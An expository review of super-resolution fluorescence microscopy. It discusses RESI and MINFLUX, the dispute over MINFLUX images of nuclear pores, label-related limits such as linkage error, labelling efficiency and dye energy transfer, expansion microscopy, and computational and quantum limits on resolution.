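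*Ångström-resolution fluorescence microscopy* (Reinhardt, Masullo and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of RESI on DNA origami with pairs of docking strands one DNA base apart, about 7 Å. Each position measurement had an error of about 2 nm. Averaging the measurements for each target (a mean of 254) reduced the error to 1.3 Å, as the formula predicts. The measured distance between the strands was 8.5 ± 1.7 Å in one origami and 9.5 ± 2.6 Å in an average of 42 origami. The camera imaged more than 2,000 origami in 100 minutes, over an area 67 μm on a side.

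The test was easier in one important respect than imaging a cell, because the designers decided which sequence went where. In a cell, RESI has to attach the sequences at random. With four sequences in equal amounts, two neighbours have a one-in-four chance of getting the same one, in which case RESI cannot separate them. Even so, Reinhardt and colleagues imaged Nup96, a protein that occurs in 32 copies in each nuclear pore, with a precision of about 1 nm. By averaging over 1,217 pores, they separated neighbouring copies that lay 11.9 nm apart sideways and 5.4 nm apart in depth. They also found that CD20, a protein targeted by some blood-cancer drugs, occurs partly in pairs on untreated cells and forms longer chains when the drug rituximab is present. According to *Low-affinity exchangeable probes for super-resolution and long-term fluorescence imaging*, RESI has since resolved individual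 sugars on fixed cells down to 9 Å.

Reinhardt and colleagues warned that permanently attached dyes disturb each other's switching when they are less than 10 nm apart, and that this would hold back MINFLUX unless it was combined with DNA-PAINT. The warning was too pessimistic for some specimens, since in 2024 Steffen Sahl and colleagues in Hell's group used MINFLUX to measure distances as small as 1 nm within single molecules. Measuring one distance in an isolated molecule is much easier than mapping crowded molecules, which also requires working out how many there are.

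### The dispute over nuclear pores

In 2020 Klaus Gwosch and colleagues, also in Hell's group, extended MINFLUX to three dimensions and to cells, and claimed a resolution of 1 to 3 nm. Their main specimen was Nup96 in nuclear pores, where it forms two parallel rings about 107 nm across and 50 nm apart, each with eightfold symmetry. In *Assessment of 3D MINFLUX data for quantitative structural biology in cells*, Prakash and Curd (2023) reanalysed the data and agreed that the localization precision was 1 to 3 nm, but disputed how well the images showed the pores.

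In the recording that the 2020 paper used to show the two rings, Prakash and Curd found a separation of 40.5 nm instead of 50 nm. The eightfold symmetry was rarely visible in single pores. Pore diameters in one recording had a standard deviation of 10 nm, compared with 4.2 nm in earlier images of the same kind of cell made with dSTORM, a version of STORM that doesn't need paired dyes. The MINFLUX images also contained far fewer localizations, about 435 per square micrometre in one case, compared with an average of 2,739 for dSTORM. The claim about living cells was based on two pores and 38 localizations.

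In *Reply to: Assessment of 3D MINFLUX data for quantitative structural biology in cells*, Gwosch, Balzarotti and colleagues (2023) defended their results by arguing that pores in a cell really do differ in shape, and that detecting this is a strength of MINFLUX. Their argument would be more convincing if dSTORM had found the same variation. They conceded that they had detected fewer of the proteins than the dSTORM work had, and attributed this to the dye, which suits STORM better than MINFLUX.

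The developers argued that Prakash and Curd had underestimated the distance between the rings by ignoring the tilt of the pores, which makes the vertical separation smaller than the true one. The developers got about 47 nm when they levelled 14 pores individually, but they did so by matching the pores to a template with the expected shape, which could have drawn the result towards 50 nm. Tilt alone would reduce 50 nm to 40.5 nm only if the pores leaned by 36 degrees, since 50 cos 36° = 40.5. Prakash and Curd estimated that the surface holding the pores sloped by only 5 degrees on average and 9 at most. They added that such a large tilt would have blurred the sharp peak they found at 40.5 nm, and that the 2020 paper had described the pores as typically parallel to the focal plane.

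Prakash and Curd have the better of this argument for that recording. For a second recording, however, their own analysis gave 50.9 nm, so the fault does not seem to lie in the principle of MINFLUX. They were also right to object to "resolution" of 1 to 3 nm. The developers hold that precision and resolution are equivalent once each fluorophore has been identified individually. But if two measurements lie 2 nm apart and each has an error of 2 nm, they could easily come from one molecule that blinked twice. (Neither side's data settle how well the method might do with better dyes, and the developers had a commercial interest. Hell co-founded Abberior Instruments, which sells MINFLUX microscopes, and two authors of the reply worked there.)

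In *Optimizing Effective Labeling Efficiency in MINFLUX 3D DNA-PAINT Microscopy*, Soeller, Bokhobza and colleagues (2025) later combined MINFLUX with DNA-PAINT. They fitted a double ring to each pore and found the two rings about 50 nm apart. They also showed why the earlier images might have been so sparse. MINFLUX locates one molecule at a time, and it took about 3 hours to find most of the detectable labels in an area of 2 square micrometres, and up to 12 hours for 25 square micrometres. RESI covered an area nearly 200 times larger in 100 minutes, because a camera records many molecules at once.

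MINFLUX can give biologists new information, but it takes time. In *MINFLUX microscopy resolves subunits of the cardiac ryanodine receptor*, Clowsley, Meletiou and colleagues (2025) studied a calcium channel from heart muscle whose four labelled parts lie at the corners of a square 16 nm wide. They located the labels to about 3 nm, and when they detected three or four corners of a channel, they could tell which way it faced in the cell. Each recording took 5 to 11 hours. In crowded areas, they often couldn't tell which corners belonged to the same channel.

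### Simulating an imperfect microscope

Jonas Ries, who also co-wrote the developers' reply, has since examined how far real MINFLUX microscopes fall short of the ideal. *Evaluating MINFLUX experimental performance in silico* (Marin and Ries, 2025) presents SimuFLUX, a program that simulates the beam, the moving parts, the fluorophores and the calculation of position. The true position is known in a simulation, so Marin and Ries could measure errors that the Cramér-Rao bound leaves out.

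For example, misaligning the plate that shapes the beam by a few hundred micrometres made the measured positions less precise and shifted them by an amount that depended on depth. The Cramér-Rao bound hardly reflected the problem. Background light also made the positions more scattered and shifted them, though the shift disappeared if the software subtracted an accurate value for the background.

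Flickering fluorophores cause an error that more photons cannot cure. The calculation assumes that a molecule's brightness changes only because the beam has moved. If the molecule happens to dim during one exposure, the software places it too close to that exposure's dark centre. Marin and Ries found that this can add an error σ_f of up to about 10 nm, which combines with the ideal error as

σ² = σ_f² + σ_CRB²,

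where σ_CRB is the precision that the Cramér-Rao bound allows. If σ_f is 10 nm and σ_CRB is 2 nm, the total is 10.2 nm. Four times as many photons would reduce it only to 10.05 nm. Cycling through the beam positions many times during each measurement averages out the flicker, but some dyes would need more than 20 cycles, which present hardware is too slow to provide.

In the simulations, MINFLUX gave more complete images with organic dyes than with activatable fluorescent proteins, although it ought to suit these proteins because they emit few photons. Many of the proteins bleached while the microscope was still searching for them or making its first coarse measurements. A second active molecule nearby also caused large errors, because it could outshine the target when the target was close to the dark centre.

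For tracking, the main obstacle was time lost between measurements. On the commercial microscope that Marin and Ries timed, calculating a position took 15 microseconds and moving the slower of its two scanning systems took 40. A fast molecule can escape in that time, so the microscope loses more of the fast movements than the slow ones, and molecules seem to diffuse more slowly than they do. In simulations, better settings let the microscope follow molecules with a diffusion coefficient 70 per cent higher than the standard settings allowed.

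The simulations are also approximate. The manufacturer's formulas for calculating position are secret, so Marin and Ries substituted published ones, and their model underestimates bleaching during the search. But the program reproduced a fault that users of the commercial microscope had noticed, in which the measured position starts tens of nanometres off and gradually approaches the true one. In the simulations, this happened when the first coarse measurement was inaccurate or the software's estimate of the background was wrong.

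## What limits fluorescence microscopes now

MINFLUX and RESI can locate a dye to about a nanometre. But biologists want to locate the protein, and the dye often sits at the far end of another molecule that is larger than the protein. Many of the proteins also never appear in the image. Better optics cannot solve either problem, so the label and the specimen now limit most of the finest fluorescence images.

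### The distance from dye to target

Biologists usually label a protein with antibodies, the molecules that immune systems use to recognize foreign matter. A primary antibody binds to the protein, and a secondary antibody carrying the dyes binds to the primary. Each antibody is 10 to 15 nm long. Microscopists call the distance between the dye and the protein the linkage error.

*Site-Specifically-Labeled Antibodies for Super-Resolution Microscopy Reveal In Situ Linkage Errors* (Früh, Matti and colleagues, 2021) measured linkage error on microtubules, stiff protein tubes with an outer radius of 12.5 nm. In the STORM images, dyes on secondary antibodies formed a shell around each tube with an average radius of 22.5 nm, so the typical dye was 10 nm outside the surface. The farthest were about 19 nm out. When the team put the dyes directly on the primary antibody, the average offset fell by only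 2.3 nm, but the shell became 40 per cent thinner and the farthest dyes were 13 nm out.

The dye sits closer to the tube than the 20 to 30 nm that two antibodies would span end to end. Früh and colleagues used simulations to explain the difference. The primary antibody has a flexible hinge, so the secondary can point in almost any direction, including back towards the tube. The distances were larger with DNA-PAINT, where some docking strands on secondary antibodies were 27 to 30 nm from the surface. The team suspects that the attached DNA forces antibodies into unusual shapes.

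Errors of this size matter for small structures. In *Experimental limitations introduced during cluster analysis in super-resolution microscopy*, Jain, Weaver and colleagues (2026) simulated a 100 nm wide cluster of 50 proteins. It appeared 105 nm wide with fluorescent proteins as labels and 142 nm wide with two layers of antibodies. They also note that nuclear pores, which are about 110 nm in diameter, measured 130 to 150 nm in antibody-based STORM images. If the geometry is simple, a microscopist can subtract the average offset, but not the random spread.

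Smaller labels reduce both. Nanobodies (single-domain antibodies) weigh about a tenth as much as ordinary antibodies. Clowsley and colleagues used them to label a fluorescent protein built into their calcium channel, and estimated a linkage error of 3 to 4 nm. A single unnatural amino acid is an even smaller label. Researchers alter the protein's gene so that the cell inserts this amino acid at a chosen position, and a dye then reacts with it. Helmerich, Beliu and colleagues put the linkage error of this method at about 1 nm in *Photoswitching fingerprint analysis bypasses the 10-nm resolution barrier* (2022). However, the method requires engineered cells, which often make far too much of the altered protein, and it can't be used on tissue from a patient.

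### How many labels fit

Dyes show a structure only at the points where they sit. By a rule from sampling theory, which Streit, Budiarta and colleagues (2025), in *Fluorescent labeling strategies for molecular bioimaging*, apply to labels, neighbouring dyes should be no farther apart than half the finest detail one hopes to see. To show detail d on a surface, the number of labels per unit area must therefore be at least

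ρ = 4/d².

Resolving 20 nm detail on a surface takes 10,000 labels per square micrometre, and resolving 5 nm detail takes 160,000. If an antibody is 10 nm across, about 10,000 fit in a square micrometre in neat rows, so antibodies cannot properly sample detail finer than about 20 nm, however precisely the microscope locates their dyes. In practice labels land at random and leave gaps. With an average of one label per 10 nm square, 37 per cent of the squares (1/e) have none.

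*Quality of biological images, reconstructed using localization microscopy data* reports simulations of complex biological structures in which label density limited the images more than localization precision did, even at unrealistically high densities. It recommends collecting more molecules, even at the cost of locating each less precisely. *Parameter-free rendering of single-molecule localization microscopy data for parameter-free resolution estimation* analysed real DNA-PAINT images of microtubules. With fewer than about 10,000 localizations per square micrometre, its method could not estimate a resolution at all, and the estimate kept improving up to 30,000 or 40,000. (These are counts of localizations, and one label can supply several.)

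The sampling rule assumes a continuous structure, such as a membrane, and it can't be met at the finest scales. At most 40,000 proteins 5 nm across fit side by side in a square micrometre, a quarter of the number of labels that 5 nm detail requires. If the specimen consists of separate molecules, as in the RESI experiments, it is enough to find each one and tell it from its neighbours. The result then depends on how many of them the microscope finds.

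### Targets that never appear

Hellmeier, Strauss and colleagues (2024) showed how to count the proteins that a label misses in *Quantification of absolute labeling efficiency at the single-protein level*. They gave each target protein a second tag as a reference, then looked only at places where the reference showed up. The labelling efficiency is the share of those places where the tested label also appeared. The reference label also misses many proteins, but this doesn't affect the result.

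A common nanobody against green fluorescent protein (GFP) labelled almost half its targets, and one against the fluorescent protein mEOS2 labelled less than a tenth. Combining two nanobodies that bind to different parts of GFP raised the labelling efficiency to 62 per cent, and adding a third label on a separate tag raised it to 76 per cent. For one antibody, changing the chemistry that attached its DNA strand cut the efficiency almost sevenfold.

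Missing labels can lead to false conclusions about biology. Receptors for epidermal growth factor form pairs when the growth factor binds. If a share f of the receptors are in pairs, and the label finds a share p of all receptors, then the share of labelled receptors that appear to have a partner is only

f × p.

Hellmeier and colleagues used three labels on the same cells, with efficiencies of 35, 49 and 59 per cent. The apparent share of pairs ranged from 13 per cent with the least efficient label to 32 per cent with the most efficient. After correction, all three gave about 50 per cent. The simple formula predicts apparent shares of 18 and 30 per cent for the least and most efficient labels, close to the observed 13 and 32 per cent.

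Incomplete detection is a bigger problem when a measurement depends on seeing several parts of the same complex. Clowsley and colleagues detected 51 per cent of the labelled sites in their test structure. If the same figure applies to their four-cornered calcium channels, the chance of detecting at least one corner of a channel was 1 − 0.49⁴ = 94 per cent, so they would have missed few channels. But they needed at least three corners to tell which way a channel faced, and the chance of detecting that many was only 33 per cent.

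Microscopes fail to record some labelled targets. When Soeller and colleagues imaged nuclear pores with MINFLUX, they detected 17 per cent of the proteins in an area of 25 square micrometres in the first hour and 55 per cent after 12 hours. Recording for longer did not significantly increase the share detected, partly because light gradually destroys the docking strands that the dyes bind to. The team then used strands with several binding sites in a row, so that damage to one site left the others working. The number of times dyes bound to each target more than tripled, and detection efficiency rose to the limit set by how well the nanobodies bind.

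### Dyes closer than ten nanometres

An excited dye can pass its energy to a molecule within about 10 nm without emitting a photon. The rate falls as the sixth power of the distance, so moving two molecules from 9 nm apart to 3 nm raises it by a factor of 3⁶ = 729. Microscopists had assumed such transfer hardly mattered in dSTORM, because only one dye in a neighbourhood should be on at a time.

Helmerich and colleagues tested the assumption on DNA origami carrying four dyes 18, 9, 6 or 3 nm apart, with single dyes as a control. dSTORM sometimes resolved the four dyes at 18 nm, but never at the shorter distances. DNA-PAINT did better but failed at 6 and 3 nm. More surprisingly, dyes 6 and 3 nm apart often flickered rapidly at the start and bleached early, whereas a dye in dSTORM normally blinks on for milliseconds and then stays dark for seconds.

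The team proposes that a dye in its bright state passes energy to dark neighbours and switches them back on. The measurements support this, because the dark periods shortened as the dyes got closer, while the blinking in DNA-PAINT, where dyes arrive and leave independently, did not depend on the spacing. A dye survives only a limited number of switches, and it may use up many of them while the operator is still aligning the sample.

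Helmerich and colleagues suggest that this accounts for the gaps in early MINFLUX images, and it probably does account for some of them. But most of the origami they imaged with DNA-PAINT also showed fewer than four sites, and the more likely cause there is that some strands were missing or could not bind.

The disturbance also carries information. The team counted a median of about 7, 15 and 33 flashes from receptors in cells carrying one, two and four dyes, so it could tell the number of dyes from the number of flashes even though the image was a single blur. The timing of the flashes also depends on the distance between the dyes, though several unequal distances are hard to separate. Ebert, Sauer and Doose have since written software that simulates the process, described in *Energy transfer leaves fingerprints in cyanine photoswitching behavior* (2026). Anyone who only wants a sharper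 image can avoid the problem by using DNA-PAINT, or dyes that blink without needing light to switch them.

### Photons, drift and fixation

Fluorescent proteins are convenient labels because cells produce them, but Jain and colleagues note that these proteins emit about a tenth as many photons as the dyes used in STORM. Localization error is inversely proportional to the square root of the photon count, so it rises about threefold, from 5 to 15 nm. DNA-PAINT avoids this problem but requires longer recordings.

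During a long recording, the specimen drifts. A microscope stage that creeps by 1 nm a minute moves 300 nm in five hours. Microscopists correct for this by tracking bright beads fixed to the glass, but beads do not help if the specimen itself changes shape. *Lightsheet localization microscopy enables fast, large-scale, and three-dimensional super-resolution imaging* lists such changes and unstable temperature among the problems of long recordings. Cooling can also make positions more precise. *Insights into protein structure using cryogenic light microscopy* describes locating dyes to ångströms on isolated, frozen protein complexes if each complex carries only a few dyes.

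Most of the sharpest images of cells show dead cells. Fixatives such as formaldehyde lock proteins in place by linking them together, but they can also hide or deform the site that an antibody recognizes. Hellmeier and colleagues therefore advise measuring labelling efficiency with the same fixation and staining as in the experiment. Their method counts the proteins that the label missed, but it can't show whether a protein moved before the fixative locked it in place.

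### Enlarging the specimen

Expansion microscopy enlarges the specimen instead of improving the microscope. Fei Chen, Paul Tillberg and Edward Boyden introduced it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015. They soaked fixed cells and brain tissue in the ingredients of an absorbent polymer, similar to the one in disposable nappies, and let it set into a gel. Chemical anchors tied the fluorescent labels to the gel, and an enzyme digested the proteins that held the specimen together. In water, the gel swelled to about 4.5 times its original size in every direction and carried the labels with it. Abbe's limit still applies to the swollen gel, but a microscope that resolves 300 nm can show detail that was 300/4.5 = 67 nm across before expansion, close to the 70 nm that the team reported.

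Later gels swell tenfold or even twentyfold. In 2024 Ali Shaib, Silvio Rizzoli and their colleagues combined tenfold expansion with an analysis of how the dyes' brightness fluctuates, and reported a resolution of about 1 nm and images showing the shapes of single proteins. Their result is harder to verify than the 2015 one, because the gel has to separate the pieces of a protein without changing their arrangement, and its own strands are a nanometre or more apart.

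Expansion also works with the methods that locate single molecules. *Molecular resolution imaging by post-labeling expansion single-molecule localization microscopy (Ex-SMLM)* used dSTORM on specimens expanded about 3.2 times. The chemicals that make dyes blink would normally shrink the gel, so the team embedded it in a second gel to keep it expanded.

Labelling after expansion eases several of the constraints. The antibodies are the same size as before but the specimen is larger, so a linkage error of 19 nm is equivalent to only 6 nm in the original cell. An antibody 10 nm across takes up the equivalent of 3 nm, so ten times as many fit in the same area. Two proteins 5 nm apart end up 16 nm apart, where their dyes hardly disturb each other. *Tracking down the molecular architecture of the synaptonemal complex by expansion microscopy* found more continuous labelling of this chromosome structure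 when the antibodies were added after expansion, presumably because they could reach more of their targets.

However, every distance measured from the image depends on the expansion factor. If the factor is wrong by 5 per cent, a nuclear pore 107 nm wide will be measured as about 5 nm too wide or too narrow. Dense structures may also swell less than the gel around them, and Streit and colleagues warn that poor anchoring can distort the specimen or lose parts of it. Expansion also spreads the labels out. A specimen that swells tenfold in each direction has a thousand times the volume, so it is much fainter unless more labels are added.

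### Living cells

Many of these remedies cannot be used on living cells, because a living cell cannot go through expansion, and antibodies and DNA strands do not easily cross its membrane. Living cells also move, and light harms them.

The cost of finer detail rises steeply. A localization microscope needs 4/d² labels per unit area to show detail d on a surface. The localization error also has to shrink in proportion to d, so each label must supply a number of photons proportional to 1/d². The total number of photons per unit area is therefore proportional to

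1/d⁴.

Suppose only one label is on at a time in every ten 250 nm squares, and each camera frame lasts 10 milliseconds. Resolving 40 nm detail takes about 1,560 frames, or 16 seconds. Resolving 20 nm detail takes four times as many frames, and each must last four times as long if the dyes are no brighter, so the total is about four minutes. A vesicle that motor proteins pull at 1 μm per second moves 20 nm in a fiftieth of a second.

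Thin structures take less time to image because they contain fewer labels. With labels every 10 nm, a filament crossing a 250 nm square has 25, while a filled square has 625. Fox-Roberts, Marsh and colleagues (2017), in *Local dimensionality determines imaging speed in localization microscopy*, found that the top speed varies by orders of magnitude between points, strands and extended areas. If the experimenter switches on too many dyes at once to save time, the software produces false structures without warning. Faster cameras also save time. Fujiwara, Tsunoyama and colleagues (2023), in *Ultrafast single-molecule imaging reveals focal adhesion nano-architecture and molecular dynamics*, cut recording times about thirtyfold, with localization precisions of 29 nm for a fluorescent protein and 19 nm for a dye.

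Faster imaging usually requires brighter light, which damages cells partly because excited molecules react with oxygen to form destructive compounds. In 2015 Sina Wäldchen and colleagues in Würzburg reported that cells tolerated red light of about 1 kilowatt per square centimetre for several minutes, which delivers 180,000 joules per square centimetre in three minutes. The cells tolerated at most about 50 joules per square centimetre of violet light. Many labels need violet light to switch them on, so this sensitivity favours red dyes that blink by themselves. Cells' tolerance of red light is also limited, and Helmerich and colleagues' ten-minute recordings of DNA origami, at 5 kilowatts per square centimetre, delivered about 3 million joules per square centimetre.

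For fast processes in living cells, biologists therefore often settle for the coarser detail of structured illumination.

### Which of these limits could move

Linkage error, low labelling efficiency and disturbances between dyes come from current chemistry. No physical law requires a label to be 10 nm long or to miss half its targets, and for each of these faults there is already a label that avoids it or nearly does. It is hard to combine their advantages in one label that also works in ordinary tissue. Label density also depends partly on chemistry, but the size of the proteins themselves limits how high it can go.

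The 1/d⁴ rule comes from photon statistics and the need to sample the structure. Longer-lasting dyes make photons easier to collect, and MINFLUX needs fewer photons for a given precision, but its error still falls only as the inverse square root of the photon count. In fixed cells, an experimenter can often collect the extra photons by adding fresh dye and recording for longer.

In living cells, damage and movement limit how much light a microscope can use and how long it can record. Chemists can make labels that emit more photons before the cell is harmed, but a label that emitted sixteen times as many for the same damage would only halve the size of the smallest visible detail.

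## Computing detail that the lens did not pass

Too much light damages living cells, so microscopists have long hoped to compute more detail from images they already have. A lens weakens detail more and more as it gets finer, until it blocks it altogether. Software routinely restores the weakened frequencies to full strength, a step called deconvolution. Through an oil lens with an NA of 1.4, stripes 200 nm apart keep about 4 per cent of their contrast, so the software multiplies both the signal at that frequency and its noise by 25. The lens passes nothing above the cutoff of 2NA/λ, so any finer detail has to be inferred.

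### What a perfect image contains

In 1964 J. L. Harris argued that a noise-free image of an object of finite size determines the object completely, however coarse the lens. His conclusion differs from Abbe's because Abbe's theory assumed a grating without edges. A finite patch of stripes is an endless set of stripes multiplied by a window, and multiplying two patterns mixes their frequencies, as in moiré fringes. Lvovsky and colleagues explain that a little of the fine pattern therefore leaks into the low frequencies that the lens passes.

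In one dimension, let p(x) be the object's brightness at position x, and let it be zero outside some interval. The strength of its pattern at spatial frequency f is

P(f) = ∫ p(x) exp(−2πifx) dx = m₀ − 2πif m₁ − 2π²f² m₂ + …,

where mₖ = ∫ xᵏ p(x) dx is called the kth moment of the object. Because the object is bounded, this series converges at every frequency. A perfect measurement over any range of low frequencies, however narrow, fixes all the moments, and the same moments then give P at the frequencies that the lens blocked. Mathematicians call this analytic continuation.

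In *On a link between kernel mean maps and Fraunhofer diffraction* (2013), Harmeling, Hirsch and Schölkopf used tools from machine learning to prove the same result for an aperture of any size or shape. They concluded that "at least theoretically, the diffraction limit is no limit". They also recovered some detail beyond Rayleigh's limit from simple real images. But the theorem assumes a perfect measurement, which a detector that counts photons can't make.

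### What noise leaves

The effect of noise is easiest to see with a set of patterns called prolate spheroidal functions, which David Slepian and Henry Pollak studied at Bell Laboratories around 1960. Any object within a given outline is a sum of these patterns. Inside that outline, the lens weakens each pattern without changing its shape. To recover the object, a computer divides the strength of each pattern in the image by the fraction that the lens passed.

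The table shows how the fractions fall for an object 114 nm wide, lit by a 500 nm laser and viewed through the example lens. The last column gives how many photons must go into a pattern for 100 of them to arrive, which is enough to measure the pattern's strength to 10 per cent.

| Pattern | Share of energy passed | Photons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.57 | 175 |
| 2nd | 0.063 | 1,600 |
| 3rd | 0.0012 | 81,000 |
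| 4th | 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 million |
| 5th | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 billion |
| 6th | 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.1 trillion |

*Quantum limits of super-resolution in reconstruction of optical objects* extends the calculation much further for an object of this relative size, down to a share of 4 × 10⁻⁵⁰. In its example, seven patterns were enough to reproduce the object's spectrum up to eight times the usual limit, but the seventh passes so weakly that about six trillion photons would have to go into it for one to arrive.

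The second pattern needs about nine times as much light as the first, and the factor grows at every step, passing a hundred at the fourth pattern. Mario Bertero and Christine De Mol showed in the 1990s that the recoverable detail therefore grows only with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. They also found that the gain is large only for objects barely larger than the blurred spot. Suppose an object is wide enough to hold 100 patterns that the lens passes well, and the measurement can use any pattern that keeps at least a millionth of its energy. Standard approximations then give about nine extra patterns, which makes the image about 9 per cent finer. A million times more light would add only about seven more patterns.

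A stronger assumption about the object helps far more. *Super-Resolution from Noisy Data* (2012) calls extending a spectrum notoriously ill-posed in general, but considers objects made only of separate points. If the points are at least 2/f apart, where f is the cutoff frequency, the error grows only as the square of the gain in resolution. For the example lens, that distance is 357 nm, twice Abbe's limit, so the lens has already separated the points and the calculation only locates them more precisely, much as PALM does.

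### Degrees of freedom

In 1955 Giuliano Toraldo di Francia described resolution by counting the independent numbers, or degrees of freedom, in an image. A lens that passes no frequency above f can deliver only about 2Xf of them across an image of width X. For the example lens and a strip 10 μm long, that is 2 × 10 × 5.6 = 112 numbers. Many different objects share the same 112 numbers, so an observer needs other information to choose between them.

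W. Lukosz extended the count in 1966 to both directions of the image, to time and to the two polarizations of light:

N ≈ 2 × (2Xfₓ) × (2Yf_y) × (2Tfₜ).

Here T is the length of the recording and fₜ is the fastest change that the instrument can transmit. Lukosz argued that the optical system fixes only the total, N. An experimenter can raise fₓ above the usual cutoff by giving up something else that isn't needed to image the specimen. If the specimen keeps still, for example, the experimenter can give up some of the capacity for showing change.

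Most of the light microscopes that got past Abbe's limit relied on a trade of this kind. Structured illumination takes longer, because it needs nine pictures to show four times as many details per unit area. Near-field probes and STED microscopes also take longer, because they scan. Expansion microscopy reduces the field of view, because a specimen that has swollen 4.5 times in each direction fills 20 times the area. Toraldo di Francia's filters also reduce the field of view, because the specimen has to fit inside the ring of light that surrounds the narrowed spot. Aberration correctors required no such trade, because they raised N by letting the electron lens use a wider cone.

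The exchange can be very inefficient. In the earlier PALM example, imaging 625 labels in a square 250 nm on a side took 6,250 frames. The lens can deliver about eight independent numbers per frame from that square, or 49,000 in all, to produce 1,250 coordinates. Counting degrees of freedom gives the minimum number of measurements an exchange needs, and it ignores noise.

Calculation can sometimes reduce the number of frames. *Super-resolution microscopy via fluctuation-enhanced spatial mode demultiplexing* (Kurdziałek, 2025) describes stochastic optical fluctuation imaging (SOFI), which lets many dyes blink at once. For each pixel, software calculates the variance of the brightness over time instead of the average. If the dyes blink independently, their variances add, and each dye contributes the square of its blurred spot. Squaring a bell-shaped spot makes it narrower by a factor of √2.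 Statistics of a higher order r narrow it by √r, so a threefold gain needs the ninth order. As the order rises, the statistics soon become too noisy to use.

### The separation of two points

All these methods use a camera placed where the lens forms the image. In *Quantum Theory of Superresolution for Two Incoherent Optical Point Sources* (2015), Tsang, Nair and Lu asked whether that is the best place to detect the light. They studied Rayleigh's problem of two equally bright points that glow independently, a distance θ apart.

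Let σ be the standard deviation of the blurred spot that each point makes. When the points are close, a camera records one spot with a standard deviation of √(σ² + θ²/4). If σ is 100 nm and θ is 20 nm, the spot is 100.5 nm wide instead of 100 nm. With N = 10,000 photons, the measured width has a statistical error of σ/√(2N) = 0.7 nm, which is more than the widening. For small separations, the Cramér-Rao bound on θ from a camera image is about

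2√2 σ²/(θ√N),

or 14 nm in this example. It doubles whenever the separation halves, and Tsang and colleagues named this behaviour "Rayleigh's curse".

They then calculated the smallest error that quantum mechanics allows for any measurement of the same light:

2σ/√N = 2 × 100/√10,000 = 2 nm.

This bound does not depend on the separation. In principle, the overlap adds no error, because the bound equals the error an experimenter would get by letting the two points shine in turn. Each point would then supply N/2 photons and have a position error of σ/√(N/2), and the two errors would combine to 2σ/√N. A camera would need 50 times as many photons to match the bound at a separation of 20 nm.

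To reach the bound, one has to sort the light before detecting it. A point on the axis of the microscope produces a wave with a single hump. If the point moves slightly to one side, the wave becomes the same hump plus a small amount of a second shape, with a crest on one side and a trough on the other. These shapes are called spatial modes. Tsang and colleagues proposed a device that sends each mode to its own detector, a method known as spatial-mode demultiplexing (SPADE). For small θ, the chance that a photon arrives in the second mode is

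θ²/(16σ²).

At a separation of 20 nm the chance is 0.0025, so about 25 of the 10,000 photons arrive there. If the two points coincided, none would. The shot noise on 25 photons is 5. A count of 20 gives a separation of 17.9 nm and a count of 30 gives 21.9 nm, so the error is 2 nm, which matches the bound. A camera records the same 25 photons mixed with 9,975 others that carry almost no information about the separation. Software can't separate them afterwards, because the recorded data already include the shot noise of the others.

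The method relies on the two points emitting independently. They lie on opposite sides of the axis, so their contributions to the second mode have opposite signs and would cancel if the waves were in step. Sorelli, Gessner and Schlawin studied a laser technique in which neighbouring molecules emit in step, in *Ultimate resolution limits in coherent anti-Stokes Raman scattering imaging* (2025). With this technique, even the quantum information about the molecules' separation vanishes as they approach each other. Lighting them with opposite sides of a spiral beam puts them out of step and helps at short distances, but the information still falls to zero as the distance shrinks further.

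### Sorting light in the laboratory

Experiments followed within months. According to Physics World's *Tapping into light’s hidden information to push fundamental diffraction limit*, four other groups tested similar schemes, and two came within a factor of two of the quantum limit. The experiments used ordinary parts, and Tsang said, "People could have done this 20 years ago, if only they knew."

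Lvovsky and colleagues report that Rouvière and others later used a spot 1 mm wide and measured separations to 20 μm with 3,500 photons and to 20 nm with 10¹³. Nearly all such experiments used laser light to imitate independent points. Mitchell and others instead used fluorescent beads 40 nm across in a real microscope. At separations down to 5 nm, they extracted more than ten times as much Fisher information as a camera would, but only after filtering out light of the wrong polarization.

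The sorter also has to be aimed exactly at the centre of the two points. A single point 10 nm off the axis sends 25 of 10,000 photons into the second mode, the same number as two points 20 nm apart. An experimenter can first find the centre with a camera, which has an error of 100/√5,000 = 1.4 nm if it uses half the photons. Lvovsky and colleagues cite a proof that splitting the time equally between camera and sorter is best for very close points. If the sorter stays misaligned, its information falls towards zero at small separations much as a camera's does, though it can keep a constant advantage.

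Imperfect sorting has a similar effect. Suppose 1 per cent of the light leaks from the first mode into the second. At a separation of 20 nm, the 25 useful photons then arrive with 100 others. If the leak is known exactly, the error rises from 2 to about 4.5 nm, still much smaller than the camera's. At 5 nm, the signal falls below two photons, and the leak hides it. Lvovsky and colleagues report that sorters for 10 to 16 modes now leak less than 1 per cent.

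### Unknown scenes

Few real specimens are as simple as the one considered so far, in which the observer knows there are exactly two equally bright points and has only one number to find.

In *Adaptive Information Mining*, Choi, Menart and colleagues (2026) adapt the measurement as they learn about the scene. Two programmable plates delay different parts of the light by different amounts. After each exposure, a computer estimates the positions and brightnesses of the points, then calculates which settings would make the next exposure most informative. In simulations with three points, 14,000 photons and five exposures, the gap between the error and the quantum bound was two to three times smaller than with a camera. When the computer optimized only for the separation of two unequally bright points, the gap was about five times smaller. But the quantum bound, which is a constant 2 nm for equally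 bright points, grows without limit as unequally bright points get closer.

When the blur is also unknown, a camera can't always tell two points imaged as narrow spots from two closer points imaged as wider or distorted spots, even with unlimited light. *Quantum Limits of Blind Superresolution Imaging* (Lian, Zhu and Cao, 2026) proved that the quantum information about the separation of two equal points is the same whether or not the observer knows the point spread function, which describes the blur. The paper proposed two instruments. One makes pairs of photons interfere and extracts half the information without measuring the blur. The other uses some of the photons to measure the blur, then sorts the rest accordingly.

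In simulations with 100 million photons, learning the blur took nearly 16 million photons and 440 settings of the apparatus. With a trillion photons, the squared error came within 7 per cent of the quantum bound, but no fluorescent dye emits nearly that many. The proof also requires the blur to be constant and identical for both points. If the blur fluctuates during the measurement, different separations can produce exactly the same light, so no instrument can tell them apart.

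For more complicated objects, the photon counts in successive modes give the object's moments, from which a computer can reconstruct it. Measuring higher moments takes far more light, so noise soon limits the reconstruction, as it does in analytic continuation. Kurdziałek calculated that blinking dyes would help, because fluctuations in a low mode also reveal higher moments. In his simulations, combining blinking with sorting measured the eighth moment with almost 1,000 times fewer frames than sorting alone. When the detectors produced false counts, the advantage grew to a factor of a hundred million, mainly because sorting alone then performs so badly. He doubts that sorting has a clear advantage over a camera for objects much wider than the spot, and suggests scanning them one small patch at a time.

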